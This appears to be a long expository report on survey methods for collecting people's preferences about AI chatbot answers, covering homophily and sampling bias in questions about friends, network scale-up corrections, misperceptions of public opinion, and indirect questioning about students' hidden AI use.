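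The paper's upper limit on the variance rises when few ties connect the parts of a network. The limit depends on the square of a number, λ₂, that runs from near 0 in a well-mixed network to 1 in one split into separate pieces. In the two-group network with equal contacts, λ₂ is at least a + b − 1. Strong homophily therefore makes reports about friends less precise, as well as less able to correct a bad sample.

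The Twitter study is a better test in this respect because it used hashtags that people had chosen themselves. Alipourfard and colleagues simulated polls about 500 hashtags among 5,409 users. Their method samples users in proportion to how many accounts they follow and asks them about their friends. For roughly 80% of hashtags, it had a smaller error than asking random users about themselves, even as the samples grew. But software calculated every "report" from the data, so nobody had to remember or guess what their friends had posted. Most of the hashtags were also rare, and a small first-person sample can easily miss a rare behaviour.

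### Why a correction needs the friends' own numbers

A researcher can remove the bias by weighting each friend by one divided by that friend's number of contacts. Somebody who appears in 20 circles then counts for a twentieth in each. In the example, two-thirds of the people in each circle have a weight of 1/20 and one-third have a weight of 1/10. The two groups' total weights are equal, so the estimate is the correct 50%.

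Alipourfard and colleagues give an estimator of this kind but note that it is hard to use, since each respondent has to calculate a weighted average over friends. It also requires information that respondents rarely have. A rater may know that a cousin opposes assisted dying without knowing whether the cousin has 50 acquaintances or 500. Weighting reports by the respondent's own number of contacts does not solve the problem, because it changes how much each respondent counts, not how often each friend appears.

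Surveys that recruit through friends can avoid this difficulty. In respondent-driven sampling, participants invite people they know, who invite others in turn. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* (2026) explains that researchers ask participants how many people they know and give less weight to those who know many, since they were more likely to be invited. This works because the invited friends answer for themselves, whereas the friends described in a social-circle survey never speak to the researcher.

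A cheaper correction uses group averages. Raters state their own preference, the share of their friends who prefer each answer, and roughly how many people they know. If members of group A know D(A) people on average and members of group B know D(B), mutual ties imply that

f = D(B)(1 − b) / (D(A)(1 − a) + D(B)(1 − b))

If members of the two groups have 20 and 10 contacts and mix randomly, a is two-thirds and b is one-third, and the formula gives the correct 50%. The formula requires raters who are typical of their group in how many people they know and whom they know. Members of an online panel may not be, and people are also poor at counting their acquaintances.

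### The same problem in counting hidden groups

Public health researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they use reports about acquaintances to count people whom ordinary surveys miss, such as those who inject drugs. In the network scale-up method, randomly chosen adults say how many such people they know. They also say how many people they know in groups of known size, such as doctors or widowers, so researchers can estimate how many people they know in total. Feehan and Salganik (2014), in *Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method*, give the example of a sample with 5,000 connections to people who inject drugs out of 100,000 connections altogether, for a basic estimate that 5% of the population injects drugs.

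They show that this estimate is right only if three ratios multiply to 1:

True size = basic estimate / (frame ratio × degree ratio × true positive rate)

Surveys usually interview only adults, who may know more adults than the population as a whole does, and the frame ratio adjusts for this. The degree ratio is the hidden group's average number of contacts divided by that of the people surveyed. The true positive rate is the share of ties to the hidden group that respondents report. It falls when members keep their status secret.

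These corrections can be large. Laga, Kunke and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating and Correcting Degree Ratio Bias in the Network Scale-up Method*, cite a survey in which HIV-positive people and dialysis patients had networks about two-thirds as large as the average. Even with perfect reporting, the method would estimate each group at about two-thirds of its true size. To correct for secrecy, *Estimating population size using the network scale up method* (2013) uses an earlier estimate that respondents report 54% of their ties to a hidden group. If a group had both problems, the method would estimate it at 36% of its true size (0.67 × 0.54), so a group that made up 5% of the population would appear to make up 1.8%. The method could similarly underestimate how many people hold a minority view on an AI answer if those people are isolated or discreet.

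Feehan and Salganik's solution is to also interview some members of the hidden group. The number of reports about a group equals the number of times its members are reported. If reports from the whole adult population would add up to 500,000 and the average member is reported by 10 people, the group has 50,000 members. To estimate that average in a study of people who inject drugs, for example, interviewers ask members how many widowers they know and how many of those widowers know about their drug use. In the researchers' simulations, each survey combined 500 members of the general population with only 30 from the hidden group. Unlike the basic method, the combined method gave unbiased estimates even with non-random mixing and incomplete reporting, as long as nobody falsely reported knowing a member. This suggests that a developer who relies on reports about a minority may need only a modest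 number of its members to check them, although finding even 30 can be hard.

Laga and colleagues propose a correction that needs no new interviews. If a group's members know many people, respondents with large networks should know disproportionately many of its members. They measure this pattern for groups of known size, check how it relates to the error in each estimate, and use that relationship to adjust the estimate for the hidden group. When they treated each known group in turn as unknown, the adjustment reduced the average percentage error by 36% in an American survey and 47% in a Rwandan one. Much of the Rwandan gain came from priests, who have unusually large networks, and without them the reduction was 15%. The method also depends on groups whose true sizes are known, such as the doctors and widowers that governments count, and nobody counts the people who prefer answer A.

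### How homophily distorts an individual's view

Averaging over a representative sample can cancel the effect of homophily, but each person's own circle is still unrepresentative. In the first example, members of group A see 80% support for answer A and members of group B see 30%, although actual support is 60%. If people use their circles to judge the whole country, both groups will overestimate how many others agree with them, a pattern called false consensus.

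*Homophily and minority size explain perception biases in social networks* (Lee, Karimi and colleagues, 2017) used a network model and a survey to study how people misjudge the size of groups. In the model, people join a network one at a time and are more likely to connect to those who already have many ties and, when homophily is high, to those who share their attribute. Each person then estimates how common the attribute is from their direct contacts. When homophily was above the neutral level, the minority overestimated its own size and the majority underestimated the minority. Both errors reversed when people tended to connect with those unlike themselves.

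The errors were larger relative to the truth for small minorities. If its members know only each other, a group that makes up half the population can overestimate its share by a factor of two at most, while a group that makes up 10% can overestimate its share by up to a factor of ten.

The researchers surveyed 101 people in the United States, 99 in Germany and 100 in South Korea about attributes such as smoking, believing in a god and giving to charity. Participants reported whether they had each attribute and estimated how common it was among their personal contacts and in their country. The researchers compared the country estimates with national surveys. The results broadly matched the model in all three countries, but the homophily figures came from participants' own reports about their contacts. People who assume that most others are like them would overstate how common their attributes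 are among both their contacts and strangers, which would produce the same pattern without any real homophily.

Participants also overestimated some small minorities that the model predicted they would underestimate. Lee and colleagues suggest that this comes from random errors. If 2% of someone's contacts have an attribute, that person can guess 10 points too high but not 10 points too low, so the errors raise the average. The same would happen with rare preferences. If the estimate is that 6% of people want chatbots to give religious advice, the true share could be 6%, or it could be smaller and raised by guessing errors.

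In the model, combining people's own impressions with those of their contacts improved estimates when people mixed with those unlike themselves, but brought no significant improvement in homophilic networks. The two-group algebra gives a similar result. Asking people about their friends' circles multiplies the sampling bias by a + b − 1 a second time. When that factor is 0.5, the 20-point first-person error shrinks to 10 points if people report on their friends and to 5 if they report on their friends' circles. When the factor is 0.9, the error shrinks only to 18 and then to 16. Real raters would also have to guess much more about people they have never met.

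These results are relevant to expectation questions as well as social-circle questions, because people seem to rely on their circles when they judge a wider population. *Socializing social sampling models* found that what students knew about their social circle predicted their estimates of what was normal among students quite well, and better than the student population's self-reported behaviour did.

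### Whether homophily can mislead a whole public

Most Americans, including supporters of climate policies, underestimate public support for those policies. False consensus does not obviously explain why supporters and opponents make the same mistake, because it pushes their estimates in opposite directions. In *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026) used mathematical models to examine whether homophily could be the cause.

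One of them, a stochastic block model, divides people into supporters and opponents and gives each pair a fixed probability of being connected. Let f be the share of supporters, p the probability of a tie between two supporters, q between two opponents, and r between a supporter and an opponent. In a large network, the average shares of support that people see around them approach

Supporters see f × p / (f × p + (1 − f) × r)

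Opponents see f × r / (f × r + (1 − f) × q)

Suppose two-thirds of the public supports a policy, and the probability of a tie is 0.6 between two people who agree and 0.3 between a supporter and an opponent. Supporters then see 80% support among their contacts (0.4 / 0.5), and opponents see 50% (0.2 / 0.4). The average over the whole population is 70%, slightly above the true 67%.

The 3-point error arises because the groups no longer have equal numbers of contacts, as they did when a representative sample gave an unbiased estimate. Supporters have more people of their own kind to meet, so with these probabilities they have 25% more contacts than opponents. Raising the probability of a tie between opponents to 0.9 makes the numbers equal. Opponents then see 40% support, and the average is exactly two-thirds. Homophily can therefore bias the estimate from a representative sample if it also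 gives one side more contacts, but in this example the bias is small and favours the majority.

The public's actual error is much larger and goes the other way. Landgren and colleagues looked for conditions that would make average estimates fall 25 to 30 points short, as they did in the survey data. With the probability of a tie between the groups held at 0.3, only about 3% of the possible combinations of the other two probabilities produced such a gap. In a second model, in which well-connected people attract more ties, the figure was about 6%. Supporters underestimated support only if they connected more readily with opponents than with each other. For example, if the probability of a tie is 0.1 between two supporters, 0.9 between two opponents and 0.3 between the groups, both groups see 40% support and the gap is 27 points. But supporters would then be three times as likely to connect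 with a given opponent as with a given supporter, and opponents would also be three times as likely to connect with a given opponent. The researchers consider such extreme asymmetry unrealistic, and studies disagree about which side is more insular.

The researchers then allowed for uncertain people pulling their estimates towards what they expected beforehand. In one version, people expect an even split and give this expectation moderate weight. Supporters who see 80% support would then estimate 67%, and opponents who see 50% would still estimate 50%. The average in the first example would fall from 70% to 61%, which is too low, but by far less than 25 points. Even then, the models produced gaps of more than 20 points only when supporters preferred the company of opponents.

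Media bias was a better explanation in the simulations. When the researchers moved opponents into the best-connected positions in a network with equally strong homophily on both sides, both groups underestimated support. Swapping fewer than 10% of positions was enough to produce this effect. However, the team's earlier study of American television did not find clear evidence that coverage as a whole over-represented opponents. The models also assume that people judge the public entirely from their connections, and the comparison relies on a single survey. The simulations are better evidence that homophily is not a sufficient explanation than that any other explanation is correct.

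The cause of the error affects which question a developer should ask. If homophily were the only cause, people answering expectation questions would mostly be describing their friends. If news coverage also misleads both sides, as it may have before the 2016 election, social-circle questions could avoid part of the error.

### Communities that no rater knows

The algebra depends on the panel's contacts including both groups, but they may include no one from an insular community. Suppose a religious community makes up 1% of a country, and 99% of its members' contacts are other members. If everyone has the same number of contacts, only about one in 10,000 of outsiders' contacts is a member. A panel of 100 outsiders with 20 contacts each then has about an 82% chance of knowing no members. A representative sample of 100 people would have a 63% chance of including at least one member, so asking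 people about themselves is more likely to reach the community in this case.

Outsiders can also mistake nonmembers for members of the community. If they do this with one in 100 of their contacts, about 99% of the people they report as members will not belong to it. The community's estimated size would look right, at roughly 1%, but the raters would be describing the views of the wrong people.

Recruiting through friends may not reach such communities either. *Randomized Recruitment Driven Sampling* notes that these methods assume ties connect the whole target population, directly or indirectly. When some chains of invitations end early, the sample also over-represents the social circles where other chains continue. A developer who wants the preferences of an isolated community has to recruit some of its members directly.

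### Circles that overlap

If 60% of people prefer an answer and 100 raters each report on ten randomly drawn friends, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, but only if no two raters share a friend. Raters recruited from the same university or town may know the same people. If every friend appears in two raters' reports, the panel covers only 500 people and the standard error is 2.2 points.

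Homophily also raises the standard error, even if no two raters share a friend. In the example with a at 0.8 and b at 0.7, raters from the two groups give very different reports, so the estimate still depends on how many of each happen to be in the sample. With ten friends per rater, the standard error is 2.8 points, compared with 4.9 for the first-person question. The 100 raters are worth about 310 first-person respondents, not 1,000. No number of friends could make them worth more than

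100 / (a + b − 1)² = 400

The limit falls quickly as groups separate. When a + b − 1 is 0.9, reports about friends can make 100 raters worth at most 123.

Simulations of respondent-driven sampling show a similar loss. In *Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2009), stronger clustering by infection status raised the variance of the estimates to 3.5 times its level under weaker clustering, because each new recruit tended to resemble the person who invited them. Raters who recruit their friends to a labelling project would create the same problem, and their social circles would also overlap. A standard error calculated as if these raters were independent would be too small. The developer could get a more realistic one by treating each group of connected raters as a single unit, but would need a record of who invited whom.

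## What people get wrong about the wider public

Respondents can draw on years of conversation when they report on friends, but they have to guess what strangers think. Americans have guessed election results fairly well, though voters learn a great deal about one another from campaigns and published polls. On other subjects, average guesses have been off from the public's stated views by 20 points or more. Most of the evidence is about climate change, the sizes of minority groups and student drinking, and very little is about AI.

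### Support for climate action that people don't notice

In spring 2021, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber asked 6,119 American adults what percentage of Americans supported each of four climate policies, including a tax on fossil fuel companies with the revenue used to cut other taxes (*Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, 2022). They took the actual level of support from polls that Yale University researchers had run the same year through the same survey company, with the same policy descriptions.

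The polls put support for the carbon tax at 67%, but the average guess was 37%. The largest gap was for building wind and solar power on public land, where support was 80% and the average guess was 43%. Depending on the item, between 79% and 88% of respondents guessed too low. Republicans' guesses were 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats', but the average guess in both parties was below half for every policy. No demographic group, whether defined by age, race or income, came within 20 points of the polled support. People with doctorates guessed 27 points too low on average, and people who had left school without a diploma guessed 28 points too low.

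The same pattern appears around the world. The Global Climate Change Survey asked about 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their income to fight global warming, and what share of people in their country would do so. Worldwide, 69% said they would, but the average guess was 43%. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) reanalysed the survey in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* and found gaps of 44 points in Guinea, 28 in Germany and 12 in Thailand. Guesses tended to be higher in countries where more people were willing to pay, so they were much more accurate about how countries compared than about the level of support in each.

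Both comparisons treat poll answers as the truth about what people think. Respondents can say yes to a carbon tax or a donation without paying anything, and some who say yes would probably not pay. A respondent who guesses 43% may be predicting what others would do rather than what they would tell an interviewer. Sparkman and colleagues point out that flattering wording should raise the guesses as well as the support, but this assumes that respondents allow for the wording's effect on other people.

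This objection applies less to questions about belief, which have produced smaller gaps. Geiger, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, surveyed 3,653 people in 11 countries about whether climate change is happening and whether humans cause it. Respondents underestimated the share of people who think humans are at least partly responsible by between 7.5 percentage points (Indonesia) and 20.8 (Brazil). The actual shares came from polls two years older than the guesses, but opinion would have to have changed a lot in that time to explain the gap in Brazil.

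### False consensus

One source of error is false consensus, which can arise even when people have only their own view to go on. Ross, Greene and House made it famous with an experiment in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977). They asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising sign. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would agree too, while those who refused estimated that 33% would.

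The two groups cannot both be right, and psychologists took the difference as proof of a bias. Dawes (1989), in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect*, objected that people's own choices are evidence about others. Suppose a student has no idea how many would wear the sign and considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. If the student then learns that k out of n people would wear it, the best estimate of the share is

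(k + 1) / (n + 2)

A student who knows only their own choice has a sample of one. Their best estimate of the share of students who would wear the sign is therefore 2/3 if they would wear it themselves and 1/3 if they would not, which is very close to what the students said.

*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* reports a similar result. Its participants answered questions about concepts such as animals and politicians, then estimated how many others would give the same answer. They expected about two-thirds to agree with them, whether actual agreement was near zero or near 80%, and their estimates rose only when agreement was higher than that. Someone with an unusual view of what makes a good chatbot answer could therefore sincerely report that most people share it.

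Errors of this kind partly cancel out when a researcher averages the guesses, but only partly. If a share f of respondents prefers answer A and everyone guesses from their own preference alone, the average guess is

f × 2/3 + (1 − f) × 1/3 = (1 + f) / 3

This is correct only when opinion is evenly divided. If 60% of the public prefer answer A, a representative panel's average guess is 53%. If 80% of an unrepresentative panel prefer it, the average guess is 60%, which matches the public's actual support even though the panelists know nothing about other people's views. Average guesses also rise with actual support when respondents have no information about others. The agreement across countries between people's guesses and actual willingness to pay is therefore weak evidence that people know what their fellow citizens think. A developer who collected guesses from raters without this knowledge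 would learn only the raters' own preferences.

### The pull towards the middle

A second source of error affects everyone who is unsure, whatever their own view. In 2022, YouGov asked Americans to estimate the size of 43 groups. On average, they thought 21% of adults were transgender, when the true figure was about 0.6%. They also underestimated groups that include most of the population. Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025), in *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, attribute this pattern to uncertain people shifting their estimates towards their prior expectations. This raises estimates of small groups and lowers estimates of large ones.

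In the version that Landgren and colleagues used in their network models, the calculation works with odds, meaning a share divided by the remainder (a share of 20% has odds of 0.25):

Odds of the guess = (odds expected beforehand)^(1 − γ) × (odds observed)^γ

The number γ measures how far people trust what they have observed. When γ is 1 they report it unchanged, and when γ is close to 0 they ignore it. The table applies the formula with γ = 0.25 to people who expect an even split beforehand and whose observations are accurate.

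| Share being estimated | Actual | Average guess | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transgender Americans | 0.6% | 21% | 22% |
| Gay and lesbian Americans | 3% | 30% | 30% |
| Bisexual Americans | 4% | 29% | 31% |
| Americans who support a carbon tax | 67% | 37% | 54% |
| People worldwide who would give 1% of income | 69% | 43% | 55% |

One value of γ reproduces all three guesses about minorities. Three figures are too few to confirm the theory, especially since a minority of respondents who answer "50%" can raise an average a lot. But if the same pull applied to judgments of AI answers, it would badly distort soft labels. If 5% of a population preferred answer B and γ were 0.25, raters would estimate 32%, and a developer would train the model as if people seriously disagreed when nearly all of them agreed.

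Uncertainty probably doesn't fully explain even the overestimation of minorities. Kardosh and Sklar argue in *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation* (2026) that members of minorities also attract more attention and are easier to remember. In experiments by their team, participants saw sets of faces in which 45% were Black, and their average estimate was above 50%, which a pull towards an even split can't explain. Participants also overestimated Black faces more than White faces when each made up 25% of a set. An unusual opinion may stand out in the same way, particularly if the people who hold it are loud.

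Researchers have had little success correcting these errors by giving respondents numerical help. In 2025, YouGov told half of a sample of 3,906 Americans that 3% of adults is about 7.8 million people and that 20% is one in five. This lowered guesses for almost everything, which made them more accurate for transgender people and gun owners but less accurate for pet owners and car owners. The average error rose. Geiger and colleagues ran a follow-up with 219 Brazilians in which they told some participants that 88% of Brazilians believe humans contribute to climate change, then asked them to estimate that figure. Those who held this belief themselves estimated 73% on average, compared with 64% among those who had not seen the figure.

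The number of answer options also matters. Geiger and colleagues asked respondents to divide 100% among five answers, so someone with no idea might enter 20% for each, rather than the 50% they might guess with two options. In every country, respondents overestimated by 6 to 11 points the small share of people who deny that the climate is changing. They also misjudged how the majority was divided. About 23% of Chinese people thought humans were mainly responsible for climate change and 64% thought they were partly responsible, but respondents guessed roughly 40% and 35%. Their combined estimate was 12 points too low, and they wrongly thought the first view was more common. Raters might similarly know that most people want a chatbot to discuss assisted dying without knowing which kind of discussion they want.

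As the table shows, neither false consensus nor a pull towards 50% can explain the low guesses about climate policy. When actual support is 67%, both produce an average guess above 50%. For the average guess to be 37% with γ at 0.25, people would have to expect about 28% support before observing anything. Landgren and colleagues warn that inferring this expectation from the low guesses and then using it to explain them would be circular. Something else must lead both supporters and opponents to guess too low.

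### Private doubts and public behaviour

One possible explanation is that people hide what they think. In pluralistic ignorance, many people misjudge what most others privately think, often because they take others' behaviour at face value while knowing their own reservations. In the standard example, Prentice and Miller's *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993), samples of 132, 242 and 94 Princeton University students compared their own attitudes to drinking on campus with those of the average student. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) included the study in *HumanStudy-Bench*, a set of classic experiments for testing whether language models behave like human participants.

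Students typically said they were less comfortable with campus drinking than the average student was. That can't be true of students on average, so they must have overestimated how comfortable others were. They did so because students drink in front of one another but keep their misgivings to themselves. Students also thought their friends were more comfortable than they were, so asking respondents about people they know well does not remove this error if those people also hide their views. Over a semester, the male students' own attitudes moved towards the norm they had wrongly perceived.

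People make similar errors about topics other than drinking. In 12 studies with 2,615 participants, *Second-Order Zero-Sum Misbeliefs* (2025) found that people overestimate how many others see life as zero-sum, meaning that one person's gain must be another's loss. Sparkman and colleagues suggest that a similar error affects liberals, who often assume that their opinions are rarer than they are. If supporters of climate policy believe they are outnumbered, they may say less about it, which leaves others with even less evidence of their support. However, correcting the belief seems to have only a small effect. When Geiger and colleagues told people how many of their compatriots shared their view of climate change, their willingness to voice that view rose by only 0.05 standard deviations.

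### News and outdated impressions

People also learn about the public from the news, which can mislead both sides at once. Landgren and colleagues showed in a simulation that this could produce the climate result, but the evidence that it does is mixed. They review earlier research that found news coverage in the 1990s and early 2000s gave people who doubted climate science far more weight than they had among scientists. A 2021 follow-up found that this continued mainly in a few right-leaning outlets. But that research compared coverage with scientific opinion, not with public opinion about policy.

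In the survey by Sparkman and colleagues, regular users of every type of news outlet underestimated support by 25 to 30 points. After the researchers adjusted for politics, age, education and other traits, Fox News viewers were further off than non-viewers, and people who followed public radio or the major newspapers were somewhat closer. Users of small left-wing outlets were also further off, which conservative coverage alone would not explain. The researchers suggest that these users may know their news source is unusual and conclude that their opinions are too. Because people choose their outlets, these results don't show that the news caused the errors.

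Impressions may also be out of date. Sparkman and colleagues cite research on a "conservative bias", in which beliefs about public opinion trail it by decades, especially when opinion has changed but laws have not. Assisted dying could easily be an example in a country where support has grown but the practice is still illegal. The lag would have to be much shorter for attitudes to AI, but opinion about a technology can change within months. A rater's idea of what people want from a chatbot may date from an earlier generation of products.

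### Faulty reasoning or a skewed circle

Dawes showed that a gap between supporters' and opponents' guesses can be reasonable. Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp (2012) made a broader argument in *Social Sampling Explains Apparent Biases in Judgments of Social Environments*. In their social sampling model, people judge a population by recalling people from their own circle and generalising from them. If the circle is unlike the population, their guess will be wrong even though they reasoned sensibly from what they know.

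The model explains opposite errors by the same process. Poor people with mostly poor friends will overestimate poverty, and rich people with mostly rich friends will underestimate it, because both groups generalise in the same way from different samples. In a Dutch national survey, respondents' descriptions of their own social circles, when averaged, matched the actual population quite closely, while their descriptions of the population were further off. This is the best argument for asking people about their circles and leaving the generalising to the researcher.

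There are two reasons to doubt that the errors are wholly reasonable. First, a careful reasoner who knows their friends' preferences should rely much less on their own. In Dawes's formula, somebody who knows the preferences of ten friends has a sample of 11, so changing their own preference moves the estimate by only 1/13, or about 8 points, compared with 33 for someone who knows only their own. The gap between the estimates of people with opposite preferences will be wider in practice if friends think alike, but a careful reasoner would allow for that. Second, *Thinking you're different matters more for belonging than being different* reviews research in which people anchored their estimates of their peers on themselves and remembered some striking examples better than others. Students from unusual backgrounds, such as those from abroad or the first in their family to attend university,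 were especially likely to misjudge what was normal at their university.

The social sampling model also has difficulty explaining why people underestimate support for climate policy. Realistic levels of homophily could not produce this error in the network models, so the explanation must also include hidden opinions, misleading news or low expectations.

The dispute affects how far developers can rely on social-circle questions. If people describe their friends accurately and go wrong only when they generalise, asking about friends avoids most of the error. If people project their own views onto everyone, their reports about friends will contain the same error. The Dutch survey supports the first explanation for characteristics such as income and education, but friends' opinions are harder to observe.

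### When beliefs about a nation beat self-reports

Studies of national character also test whether people can describe their compatriots accurately. In *National Character Does Not Reflect Mean Personality Trait Levels in 49 Cultures*, Terracciano and colleagues (2005) asked nearly 4,000 people to describe the typical member of their own culture. They compared these descriptions with average personality scores, drawn from self-ratings and from ratings by people who knew the person rated. Members of a culture tended to agree about its typical member, but their descriptions had almost no relation to the averages, so agreement among raters does not guarantee that they are right about the population.

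However, the averages themselves may be wrong. In *What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?*, Heine, Buchtel and Norenzayan (2008) examined one trait, conscientiousness. To check ratings without relying on opinion, they used signs of conscientious behaviour in each country, including how fast people walked, how quickly postal clerks worked and how accurate public clocks were. Countries that people described as conscientious tended to score well on these measures, but countries whose people described themselves as conscientious did not.

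Heine and colleagues explain this by the reference-group effect: people who rate themselves compare themselves with those around them. Someone who arrives five minutes late may feel unpunctual in a country where everyone is on time, but very punctual in one where everyone is half an hour late. Each rating can be accurate by local standards, but comparing countries' average ratings ignores the differences between those standards. Asking about the typical member of a nation encourages people to compare that nation with others, so their answers can preserve a difference that self-ratings remove.

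The result covers a single trait, and people may have inferred that trait from wealth, since richer countries tend to have both accurate clocks and a reputation for diligence. The result still points to a weakness in some first-person preference data. When raters score how "direct" or "respectful" an answer is, or rate it on a slider as in PRISM, raters in two countries may give the same score by different standards. A choice between two answers that every rater sees is much less vulnerable, because each rater compares the answers with each other. Developers who want to compare countries can use such choices to reduce the problem without asking anyone to describe their nation.

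### What people think others think about AI

Research on AI attitudes has begun to find similar gaps. *Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026) reports an online survey of 309 people and three laboratory experiments with about 250 participants each. Participants consistently underestimated how positive others were about AI, which made them less willing to adopt it themselves. If raters make the same mistake when they judge chatbot answers, asking what they expect others to prefer could favour cautious answers that few people want.

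Other studies measure beliefs about how AI affects other people or how often they use it, rather than what they think of it. *I see a double-edged sword* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans about the effects of ChatGPT on themselves and on others. *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* (Setionago, 2026) reports that people expected others to use AI for help with communication more often than they would themselves, but people could believe this and also think the public dislikes AI. None of these studies compares a national poll of opinions about AI with the same public's guesses at the result, and none has people predict which of two AI answers others would prefer. The size and direction of the error for AI preferences are therefore unknown.

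### Wording the question

These errors are a reason to ask respondents about people they can observe rather than about "most people" or "the public". Naming a smaller population is not enough. Sparkman and colleagues also asked respondents about their own state, and the guesses were no more accurate than those for the whole country on the two items they could check, concern about climate change and support for a carbon tax. Almost everyone in a state is a stranger to the respondent, whereas respondents know the people in their own circle, even if they know some of those people's opinions poorly.

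For the two answers on assisted dying, a developer could ask:

- Think of the adults you have talked with in the past month. How many of them have you heard give a view on assisted dying?
- Of those people, how many do you think would prefer answer A?

The opening question separates respondents who have something to report from those who would be guessing. If a developer asks "What would most people prefer?" instead, both groups will answer, and the developer cannot tell which answers are guesses. Asking for a number of people also avoids some problems with percentages, although respondents with large social circles will still have to estimate.

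This wording over-represents people who talk about their views, and the Princeton students who felt uneasy presumably did not. The answers also describe respondents' social circles, so the developer has to correct for homophily and for differences in how many people respondents know before treating the result as an estimate for a country. The evidence for this wording comes from elections and social surveys, not from judgments of AI answers. If most respondents answer "none" to the opening question, a developer would do better to recruit a more representative panel and ask people for their own preferences.

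## Whether asking about others gets more honest answers

People may not answer honestly when asked about their own preferences. Researchers who suspect this sometimes use indirect questioning, where they ask respondents about other people in the hope that they will reveal about others what they hide about themselves. A student who would never admit to cheating can say without embarrassment that classmates cheat, and the researcher treats the answer as a clue to what students do, including the one who gave it.

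Asking people about others is meant to reduce social desirability bias. Alex Imas, a University of Chicago economist, describes two forms of this bias in the Chicago Booth Review podcast interview *Why Students Lie About Using AI* (2025). Some people fear what others will do or think if they tell the truth, and some don't want to admit the truth even to themselves. Promising anonymity may reassure people who fear punishment, but it does little for people who would be ashamed of the answer in private.

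### Students who report that other students use AI

The best-known application to AI concerns whether students use it, not which answers they prefer. Surveys of AI use in similar settings disagree by up to 40 percentage points, and Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI Use*, suspected that some respondents were hiding their use. In the winter of 2024–25 they asked 338 undergraduates at the University of Chicago about their own use of AI and about other students' use. About 60% said they used it themselves, while respondents put the share of other students who used it at about 90%.

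The researchers then showed these results to a separate sample of 98 undergraduates and asked why the figures differed. Most pointed to shame. According to The Hechinger Report, an education news site, respondents said that admitting to AI use was like admitting to being lazy or unable to do the work alone, and one mentioned fear of expulsion. But another thought that only a few students relied on AI for coursework and that they made everyone else assume it was normal. *Underreporting of AI use* concludes that social desirability bias is a major cause of the gap. Imas told the podcast that the true figure was probably close to 90%.

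### Why the gap proves little by itself

The gap combines two possible errors:

Gap = (true share − share who admit it) + (share reported for others − true share)

The expression in the first brackets is underreporting of oneself, and the other is overestimation of other people. The survey measured only their sum, which was 30 points. Several combinations fit equally well:

| True share of students who use AI | Underreporting of own use | Overestimation of others' use |
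|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 points | 30 points |
| 75% | 15 points | 15 points |
| 90% | 30 points | 0 points |

The University of Chicago, in its account of the study, reasons that the two figures should match on average because every respondent belongs to the same population as their peers. This would be true if people knew what their peers did, but they often misjudge others, even on subjects that embarrass nobody. In the global climate survey, for example, far more people said they would give part of their income than their compatriots expected. A researcher who trusted reports about others would conclude that many respondents had exaggerated their own generosity, but the same gap would appear if the self-reports were accurate and people were too cynical about their neighbours.

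The 90% in the Chicago survey may also not estimate how many students use AI, because of how the question was worded. The Hechinger Report describes the figure as the share of students who believed that the average student uses AI, and Imas describes a question about "a representative friend". If students answered yes or no, the figure measures how many think a typical student uses AI. Suppose 60% of students use AI and everyone knows it. Every respondent could then truthfully answer yes, and the survey would show 100% for others and 60% for self. Asking who will win an election has the same drawback as a measure of support.

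The yes-or-no form would give the right figure if students had no idea what others did and described themselves when asked about a friend. If 90% used AI, 90% would then say that the friend did. Indirect questioning works best in this case, where respondents reveal their own behavior without admitting to it, and worst when they know a lot about other people. A social-circle question needs respondents who know about others, because it depends on them reporting what they have observed.

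The students also estimated how many days a week they and others used AI. The most common answer for themselves was zero to one, while the median estimate for others was four to five. These answers avoid the yes-or-no problem, although Imas compared the most common answer to one question with the median answer to the other. They suggest that the gap is real but don't show which error caused it.

### Evidence on each error

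Researchers need evidence of how much students hide that does not depend on guesses about other students. The explanations from the 98 undergraduates don't provide it, because most of these students were speculating about why strangers had answered as they did. Someone who believes that nearly everyone uses AI will naturally suspect that people who deny using it are ashamed.

Interviews offer more direct evidence of concealment. In *Stuck in a Spiral* (2026), 19 computing students described how they used AI around other people, and most hid it from classmates and instructors, some by closing tabs or dimming their screens. Eight were comfortable telling close friends or using AI where others were already doing so openly. However, the students admitted this to a researcher, so people who hide something from classmates may still report it in a survey. Concealment also makes indirect questioning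 less informative, because students cannot report AI use that their classmates have hidden from them.

Other students seem fairly willing to confess. *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses* (2025) reports an anonymous pilot survey in which about a third of students who had generated code with AI admitted to plagiarising with it, and concludes that students are not shy about admitting this anonymously. The survey does not show how many of the other two-thirds had plagiarised without admitting it. Of 15 students offered an interview, only one accepted. The others may have trusted the anonymous form more, or they may just have been busy.

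Imas also reports seeing ChatGPT open on students' laptops from the back of the lecture room. He adds that a colleague ran a class's mostly take-home assignments through detection software and found that 40% were entirely AI-generated. This suggests heavy use, but a result like that from one class could easily occur if the true rate of use were 60%. In *Generative AI in Higher Education*, Contractor and Reyes (2025) directly asked students at another selective American college, and over 80% reported using AI academically. The campuses may differ, but the result shows that students will report high AI use in some surveys without indirect questioning.

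Students may also overestimate how common AI use is among their peers, because they hear one another talk about ChatGPT and see it on screens but don't notice when someone works without AI. The Hechinger Report compares this with drinking, drug use and casual sex, which students often think are more common among their peers than they really are.

Imas suggests a way to distinguish the explanations. Where managers want staff to use AI, employees who avoid it have a reason to exaggerate their use. If social desirability bias causes the gap, the gap should reverse there, with employees reporting more use for themselves than for their colleagues. If people overestimate others' use only because it is visible, employees should still report more use for their colleagues than for themselves. Imas presents this as a prediction rather than a finding.

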